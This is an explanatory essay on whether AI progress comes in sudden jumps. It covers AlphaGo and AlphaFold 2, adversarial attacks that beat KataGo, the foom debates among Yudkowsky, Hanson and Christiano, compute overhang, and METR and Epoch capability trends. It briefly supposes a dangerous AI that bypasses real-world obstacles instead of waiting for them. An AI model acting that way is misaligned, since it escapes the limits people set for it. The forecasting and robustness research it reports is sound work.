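When CASP added RNA in 2022, the four best groups relied on physical models and expert judgement, and the groups using deep learning did clearly worse. AlphaFold 3 later beat other automatic methods on ten of the RNA targets, but it did not beat the best group that used human experts. The assessors found no breakthrough in RNA prediction in 2024 either.

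A shortage of data is a plausible cause of RNA structure prediction lagging behind protein structure prediction. OpenFold, the open copy of AlphaFold 2, did much worse when trained on only 1,000 protein chains. The known RNA structures number in the low thousands, and many are near-copies of each other. The shortage probably isn't the only cause. RNA has four letters where proteins have twenty, so each position in an alignment carries less information, and many RNA molecules are very flexible.

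Driverless cars have improved much more slowly than Go programs. Google started its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, 2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But California barred the cars from freeways the same year, after several had driven into a construction closure.

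*From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) argues that Go is hard in many of the same ways as driving, since both have a fuzzy goal and an enormous number of possible solutions. This seems only half right, because the rules of Go clearly determine who won, even though it is hard to say exactly what makes a position good. A good drive has to be safe, legal, comfortable and reasonably quick, and no rule combines these into one number.

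Even deaths, the clearest part of a self-driving car's score, take a long time to measure. American roads have a little over one death per hundred million miles, so a company would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to learn whether new software had changed that rate. A Go developer can compare two versions of a program in a few hundred games. Simulators help with driving, but they leave out some of the strange situations that matter most.

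| Domain | Automatic score | Source of examples | Earlier large-scale effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | unlimited practice | yes | about a year ahead of trend |
| Atari games | yes | unlimited practice | yes | small gain in the best median score |
| StarCraft II | yes | practice and human games | little | large gain, no good trend |
| Dota 2 | yes, with added points | unlimited practice | little | large gain, no good trend |
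| RNA structure | for solved structures | few structures | little | no jump up to 2024 |
| Driving | partial | real driving, imperfect simulators | yes | gradual |

These cases fit the idea that sudden gains need a good way to score results, many examples and no earlier large-scale effort. The RNA case shows that a well-funded team starting work on a neglected problem isn't enough to produce a sudden gain. However, six cases chosen because they are well known are a weak test, and most of the entries are judgement calls.

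### How a weak player beats KataGo

Even with unlimited practice, a Go program that plays only against itself may never meet the situations it handles badly. Wang and colleagues exploited this by training a program to beat KataGo rather than to play well.

Their attacker started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, the researchers switched to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

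The first attacker took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games this way, but only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then blocked these early passes and repeated the training.

The new attacker used 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

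| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| no search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and the attacker still won most of its games. (The last two figures come from only 50 games each.)

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, a head start that would almost guarantee a professional a win against anyone. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Fine Art and Sai in the same way.

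In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of the other defences alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, in case the weakness came from processing the board one small area at a time.

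| Defence | New attack | Games won by the attacker | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, 2023 version | different ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, 2023 version | "gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions, 2024 version | larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
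| Nine rounds of attack and defence | newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer network | ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

The "gift" attack was a new type. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a position forbids that. The other attacks were all versions of the ring attack, and a person who can defend against one can easily defend against the others.

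The defences did make attacks harder. The 2023 version's losses to the new ring attack fell from 65% to 27% with 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group. The newly trained attacker that beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little compute. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them, so training on a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program. The transformer had the same weakness, so they suspect that self-play causes it. A program playing against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so that opponent never exploits it, however many games they play. Training against a varied group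 of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, might work better, but the researchers didn't test this on Go.

### What an average rating leaves out

An attacker that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo should be rated about 620 points higher under Elo's formula. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat almost every time. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, because each player's strength is represented by a single number.

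The rating formula works well as long as players meet ordinary opponents who are trying to play well. AlphaGo's jump is a real gain by this measure, since older programs were rated the same way. But average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. The worst case matters more in driving than in analysing Go games, because a car that handles nearly every road perfectly may still fail at an unusual construction site. It also matters wherever someone has a reason to look for weaknesses.

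Ratings from games between programs may also overstate the programs' lead over people. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, a gap that would equal about six handicap stones at the amateur rate of 230 points per stone. KataGo is probably at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero, but in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with only two handicap stones.

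Two stones are worth about 17 points at the start, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). After a heavy defeat in the first game, Shin won the second by 4½ points without any trick, by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won the last game by 11½ points.

The conditions favoured Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The result was still a surprise, because KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly at a two-stone handicap before, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) notes. A stone is worth more between very strong players than between amateurs, and Shin has had years to learn from programs like KataGo. Even so, the gap between six stones and two is a reason not to treat a large Elo lead as an equally large lead over people.

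### Explaining jumps after the event

Anyone who already knows which fields jumped can find a list of features that fits them. For example, the definition of earlier investment above fit proteins only after it was narrowed to large-scale engineering, and nobody would have had a reason to narrow it without knowing about AlphaFold 2. Hassabis's lecture has a related weakness. He lists six other applications, including weather forecasting and the control of fusion plasma, but no problem that met his criteria and that DeepMind failed to solve. He also conjectures that learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern found in nature, which is too broad to suggest which fields will jump first.

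DeepMind began working on proteins in 2016, soon after the Lee Sedol match. Choosing that problem was a kind of prediction that it could make progress there. The prediction came true, which counts in DeepMind's favour, but it would be stronger evidence if DeepMind had published its reasons at the time, along with the other problems it considered.

A proper test would start with fields that haven't jumped yet. Researchers would choose a metric and a past rate of progress for each field, and people who didn't know the study's purpose would judge which features each field has. The researchers would publish these choices and judgments in advance. Suppose that over the next ten years, 8 of 20 fields with the features make a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the past rate, compared with 2 of 20 fields without them. If the features made no difference, a gap at least that large in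 the predicted direction would appear about 3% of the time.

RNA structure prediction offers a quicker test of one feature, plentiful data. If a lack of data is holding back accuracy, it should rise sharply soon after laboratories publish many thousands of varied new structures. A jump while the archive is still small, or slow progress after it has grown, would count against the list of features.

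## What have people inferred from these cases about the speed of AI progress?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long public debate about how AI would develop. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people adding improvements over decades. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which one AI would race ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours, largely by redesigning itself. AlphaGo Zero gave them new evidence to argue over in October 2017.

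### One simple program

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued roughly as follows:

- If AI progress depends on the knowledge people have built up in each domain, and on special components from many companies, then one laboratory with a simple design should not be able to pull far ahead.
- AlphaGo Zero had a simple design, used no human games and passed everyone. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them in about two years, without any program improving its own design.
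- So those barriers are weaker than Hanson thought, and AI could advance very fast even before it can improve itself.

Hanson's reply has a different starting point:

- Computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data.
- These tools have come nowhere near producing human-level AI, because most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part.
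- AlphaGo Zero is one more simple tool.
- So it is little evidence about whether a single system could outgrow the rest of the world across the whole range of economic work.

The Go evidence mostly supports Yudkowsky's factual premise about what AlphaGo Zero did, but he exaggerated how far behind the earlier programs were, since they had beaten former champions with a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo Zero's lead also didn't last. By 2019 Facebook and David Wu had both built superhuman programs from DeepMind's published method, although Yudkowsky had thought that other groups couldn't build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both.

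Go has much less bearing on Hanson's premise that broad systems need many parts, because playing Go is a single task. One reader did find a connection. AlphaGo Zero improved by losing parts, so a complicated system may just be a sign that nobody has found the right simple one yet. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said that a long run of AI systems getting more capable without getting more complicated would be persuasive, but that one example wasn't. (Hanson also estimated that human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.)

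Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system suited to self-play and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI. He admitted that he had lost money betting against its progress, but he counted the result in his favour because reality was more extreme than his own position. That is reasonable only if his view made the result more likely than Hanson's did, and neither man had given a probability beforehand.

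*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013, puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, was a dead end. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike, that improvements would spread between projects, and that computing power would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The game programs support both men, because AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, and its method then spread quickly to other groups, as Hanson would have expected.

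### Do jumps need neglect?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to change the world quickly but without a sudden jump. His test is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online and disagreed about what AlphaGo showed.

Yudkowsky thought the important fact was that a small amount of new technology had produced a large jump in performance. He argued that an earlier system can contain 95% of the technology but have far less than 95% of the effect. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without limit at 1.001. He saw AlphaFold 2 as another such case, because its pieces had precedents across AI but only DeepMind knew how to put them together.

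Christiano replied that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. Few people had spent money on Go programs, so easy improvements remained. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI before it can transform the world, and by then a newcomer would find very few easy improvements left.

They returned to the size of the jump a week later, in a conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. (Ajeya Cotra is an AI forecaster.) Christiano first put DeepMind's best Go program about five years ahead of its nearest competition. He then worked it out from the ratings. The program was about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012, and the earlier trend was about 200 points a year:

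3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps, which left seven to nine years. His final best guess was ten, and he agreed that this was a lot more than five. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone equals 12 years of progress at 230 points a year, which is close to his guess. Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in handicap stones, since people can search for a metric that makes the past look predictable. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that his trend graph was older than AlphaGo.

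Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about when to expect another jump, but they could have largely agreed about the size of this one. Christiano's view implies that the jump in chess should have been smaller than the jump in Go, because people had worked hard on chess for decades, and it was much smaller. Yudkowsky guessed that a graph of chess strength would show a small jump for Deep Blue and another for AlphaZero, though he said he had no strong opinion. In DeepMind's own matches, AlphaZero was at most about a year ahead of the trend.

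AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for Christiano. Universities had far more people working on protein structure than DeepMind did, so his explanation works only if progress depends on one team's engineering and computing power rather than the field's total effort. He said he didn't know how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that AlphaFold 2 wasn't worth much. He also said he is surprised when research turns out to be worth far more than it cost. The computing for AlphaFold 2 probably cost several million dollars, and a single experimental structure can cost $100,000 to $300,000. If the predictions have saved laboratories the equivalent of even a hundred structures, they have saved $10 million to $30 million. Adding salaries to the cost would narrow the gap, but the savings could also be much larger.

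Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the technology than it sounded. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from below human level to above it in two hours if it was already improving itself, but in a couple of years if the process was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano also expected it to take roughly a couple of years. Cotra thought much of the dispute was about how much earlier, weaker systems would already have changed the world.

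Christiano expects an AI that could improve itself explosively in a month to come years before any that could do it in a day. Yudkowsky thinks there may be a threshold, as in a nuclear reactor, below which self-improvement hardly gets started. AlphaGo can't settle this, because people designed every new version.

### EfficientZero

In November 2021 the two men had a new example to argue about, EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play. It was a modified version of MuZero, the DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game. MuZero's model had learned only from rewards, values and moves, a few numbers per step. EfficientZero also compared the hidden state its model predicted with the one it calculated from the next actual screen, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step. Its average score was 2.7 times the previous best for that amount of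 play, and its median score was 2.8 times the previous best median.

In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky at first said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view for modern AI. DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero, and he considered this line of research the closest to general AI. He also pointed out that a ratio of scores means little, and that it is more useful to ask how much more play the earlier program would have needed to do as well. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, estimated about four times as much.

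Christiano found a fourfold gain believable, though he suspected the true figure was higher. He guessed that the previous two years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, an average of about 2.8 times a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes 16 months, so if it arrived in a year, it was only four months ahead of the trend. Even a tenfold gain in a year would have been little more than a year ahead.

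Christiano also thought the record had been easy to beat. MuZero had not been designed to learn from so little play and had never held this record. The previous best program, SPR, came from a small academic group. SPR already predicted hidden states but had no tree search, and combining the two was an obvious step. Christiano said he would have been more surprised by the result if DeepMind had recently made a similar effort and failed. Even then, he would have given a new project a 10% to 20% chance of making big progress.

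Yudkowsky replied that if two years of neglect can explain a jump in Atari performance, the last step to general AI might also come from a neglected area. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expects the research that leads to general AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. A big commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would have been very surprised if the EfficientZero paper had turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

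Yudkowsky also asked whether the many benchmarks that had improved smoothly should then count for Christiano, since most of them weren't profitable either. Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot improve gradually. That is a fair general point, but weaker than his claim about transformative AI. Results from small fields can support it and still be weak evidence of what happens when trillions of dollars are at stake.

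### Can people see the spending coming?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, has argued that AlphaGo's jump came from a jump in resources. If results improve with spending along a known curve, a forecaster can judge how likely a jump is by estimating how likely a sudden increase in spending is. He tried this for general AI with an extreme case, a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that had run for five years. It would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest known AI projects, which cost about $100 million. The computing power used in the largest projects was growing so fast that an increase of that size equalled slightly less than four years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

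Others have made similar arguments, including Miles Brundage, who adjusted for hardware. One commenter thought that funding gaps as large as the one in Go were unlikely for commercially useful systems. Another replied that very few groups were explicitly trying to build human-level AI and that DeepMind was by far the best funded of them, so a similar gap might exist there. That reply is weaker now that DeepMind has more rivals.

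Shah's account of AlphaGo is incomplete, because the relevant curve wasn't known in advance. Adding computers to Crazy Stone would have brought diminishing gains, and after a rough adjustment for hardware, AlphaGo running on one machine is still about 580 Elo points ahead. Google's spending also paid for skilled researchers, and nobody had a curve showing how many Elo points a good research team would add. Shah's argument works better for large language models, where companies can measure how performance changes with computing power before they spend the money.

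### AI Impacts' low prior

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that large jumps are rare across technologies, so the starting probability of one near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, should be low unless AGI is different in some relevant way. AI Impacts reviewed the reasons people give for thinking AGI is different and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

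One argument for expecting sudden jumps in AI capability is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, which somebody could find all at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps. Another argument is that humans accomplish far more than chimpanzees despite being close relatives. But evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, whereas AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so they should get useful intermediate versions.

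AlphaZero has its own entry on the list, but AI Impacts hadn't checked whether it was a discontinuity. It thought that a single jump among many areas of AI would barely raise the odds of one elsewhere. It would take the argument more seriously if recent AI had produced a substantial discontinuity on a metric that people had already been trying to improve. People had already been trying to improve both Go ratings and CASP scores. Whether the jumps were substantial depends on how far back the trend goes, since AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 each represent more than ten years of progress only at the slower of the plausible past rates. By AI Impacts' standard, the cases should therefore raise the odds of a jump elsewhere somewhat, though those odds started very low.

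### The compute overhang argument

A short lead in AI could matter more than a short lead in other technologies because developing an AI system usually takes far more computation than running it. A laboratory that had just trained the first human-level AI could therefore run a great many copies at once on the computers it had used for training. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its practice games but only four to play a match, so the same machines could have run 1,250 copies of it. A method that needed a tenth as much computation to run would allow 12,500 copies on the same chips.

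AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but each already has a slightly worse one. Running many copies can make an existing jump larger but doesn't create one. Before AlphaGo, anyone with 5,000 processors could have run many copies of Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle the argument, which still depends on whether the first system of a new kind would be far better than whatever was already running on those computers.

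### A different kind of AI

Byrnes (2025) thinks that the first system of a new kind would be far better than the systems before it. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better than people in essentially every domain. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. The brain shows that such a learning method exists, and he thinks the method's core must be fairly simple because the instructions for building the brain fit in the genome.

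He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch might take about one gaming GPU. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects only 0 to 30 person-years of further research before superintelligence, which could take zero to two years even if the system doesn't improve itself. He also expects that the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human level.

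AlphaZero is one of his reasons. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. AlphaZero learned without human examples. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a weaker version of any new method would come first. This version would probably run on a huge computer cluster, and people would combine it with language models. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

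Greenblatt also read the Go evidence differently. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best, while its total computation grew less than threefold. But programs had taken years to cross the human range in both Go and chess. He estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, if developers choose a suitable network size at each stage. A company with spare computers could still do this quickly, but the extra computation is substantial.

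How quickly Go programs went from impressive to beating the best humans depends on when they first became impressive. They beat Lee Sedol about five years after Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, but only five months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Byrnes prefers something like the second reading. He compared today's language models to the older Go programs and the future method he expects to AlphaGo, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that, by this analogy, language models would first automate a good deal of human work, and then a new method would overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That change would be fast, but very different from the one Byrnes has in mind, which involves a small team with a few chips.

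The history of Go programs fits Greenblatt's version better, because AlphaGo needed a large cluster to beat Fan Hui and the large reductions in computation came later. Other readers disagreed about whether evolution supports the same conclusion. One said that evolution can only add changes that are useful at the time, so partial versions of the brain's method must also work. Another replied that someone copying a steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place.

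Byrnes suggested that nobody has found such a powerful method yet because it may be hard to find, just as many mathematical proofs look simple afterwards but took great effort to discover. He expects language models to help with the search only in the way that ordinary research tools do.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander asks how new a "new paradigm" would have to be. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so it may share most of its history with current language models. A modest change of method could still produce a jump, as AlphaGo did with mostly familiar parts, but the companies already leading the field would be well placed to make that change.

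### From three cases to a forecast

People who expect sudden progress in general AI often reason from narrow skills to broad ones. AlphaZero's method worked in three games, but no single network could play more than one of them. A broad measure of ability averages over many tasks, so if performance on one task in a hundred jumps 20 years ahead of trend and the rest stay on trend, the average moves ahead by about ten weeks. For broad ability to jump, performance on many tasks must improve together, which requires a shared cause. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both believe in such a cause, a general core of intelligence, but these three systems can't show that it exists because each learned one task at a time.

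Doing well on a benchmark is also very different from having power in the world. Yudkowsky told Christiano that AlphaFold 2 had not affected the real world much, because people could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He expects a dangerous AI to bypass such obstacles rather than wait for them. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are not evidence about that, since they only did the tasks they were given. They are better evidence for the weaker claim that a system can lead its field by years and change very little outside it.

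The riskiest inference people draw from these three systems is about how often similar jumps will happen. People discuss these systems because they were unusually successful, and all three came from one company. If there were 30 areas of AI where a jump would have been equally striking, and each had a 10% chance of one between 2015 and 2020, we would expect three jumps. If there were 300 such areas, three jumps would suggest a chance of only 1% each. We can't tell from the three cases alone how many such areas there were.

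Christiano similarly complained that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by citing isolated events that Christiano would have given a 10% chance, while ignoring the other 90% of the time, when progress was boring. Yudkowsky complained that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Advance predictions would help with both problems, and the two men spent much of their time looking for some. They considered machine translation, self-driving cars and the income from OpenAI's coding model, Codex, but had trouble finding a bet that would distinguish between their views. Yudkowsky thinks most of the path to general AI is unpredictable, and Christiano's firmest predictions are about a time when far more money is at stake.

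## Has general-purpose AI advanced in jumps of this kind?

On broad measures, AI ability was already growing fast and began growing faster in about 2024, with at most a small jump at that point. The best candidate for a jump is the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They were roughly a year ahead of the earlier trend, but the faster growth since then has added much more than that initial gain.

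### AlexNet's two-year baseline

Many people date modern AI to AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. It got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every entry in the previous two years had got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this 3 years ahead of trend if progress is measured by the error rate, 4 years by its logarithm and 6 years by its reciprocal. All three are below the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

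However, ImageNet had run only twice before, so the past rate comes from two results. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, which gives:

discontinuity = (25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

If the 2011 winner had done one percentage point worse, the answer would have been over 6 years, or almost 12 using the reciprocal. AlexNet is therefore weak evidence either way. ImageNet also measured only one task, but AlexNet mattered because its methods spread widely, including to Go.

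### The length of tasks AI can do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, times them, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve for each model:

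chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with tasks in place of opponents.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The earlier doubling times in the table come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by Ryan Greenblatt (2025).

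| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10 times |

This is a large acceleration but not a jump. Greenblatt had thought eight-hour horizons were possible by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. Companies did this, but he saw no very large jumps.

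Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes it very hard for such a fast-growing quantity to show a big discontinuity. If the horizon doubles every 210 days, a ten-year jump from one hour would take it straight to about 170,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work. At the 2026 rate, a one-year jump would multiply the horizon by ten. People could find that very sudden, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

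The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could change too.

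Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated progress in the years when horizons were under 30 minutes, but it can't explain the faster growth since March 2025.

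AI time horizons appear much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained, like work for a new hire with no background knowledge, whereas most real work depends on context (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A constant 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmarks at the current doubling time. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated.

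### A small step and a steeper slope

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works somewhat like an Elo scale, estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

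Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only those that set a record when they came out. The non-reasoning line rises by about 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

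The results are similar for individual models. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points three months after it was set, about ten months ahead of trend. If o1-mini and the full o1, released that December, count as one jump, the gain is 12.7 points in six months, or a year and a half ahead of trend. Epoch AI's data also include a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time if the old trend continues. The score for o1-mini was inside that range and the score for o1 was above it, so the first reasoning model alone was not a clear break from the trend.

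It's also possible that there was no step. If the steeper line is extended backwards, it crosses the other in early February 2024, so a trend that steepened around then could have reached the same level. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found something similar, dating a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

The reasoning line's steeper slope has made much more difference than its initial step. By September 2026 the line was about 20 points above where the old line would have been, or just over three years ahead at the old rate. The step accounts for less than a quarter of that gap.

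Some older technologies changed in the same way. AI Impacts found that the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, was 19 years ahead of trend when it set the air speed record in 1956. The record then rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. The doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the printing press was introduced, a change in growth rate close to the one in the capabilities index.

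To check whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and tested how well each predicted later results. A fit made of two separate lines predicted best on the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't settle whether there was a step. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

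The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, for much the same reason that self-play worked in Go. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

The index showed no second break by autumn 2026. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 166. The reasoning trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted a score between 165 and 168 for September and October.

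### A sharper break before reinforcement learning

OpenAI has published another measure that did change abruptly in 2026. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text. Their loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so lower is better. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 of its models, using its own code as the test text.

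In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss as much as more than five years at the old rate, so by November OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend.

Several models shared this gain, so it is also a steeper trend. The old trend was nearly flat, so any improvement looks like many years of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test uses little text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, which Mowshowitz doubts.

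Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to what the finished model can do, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made this point when replying for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists some of his examples. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index.

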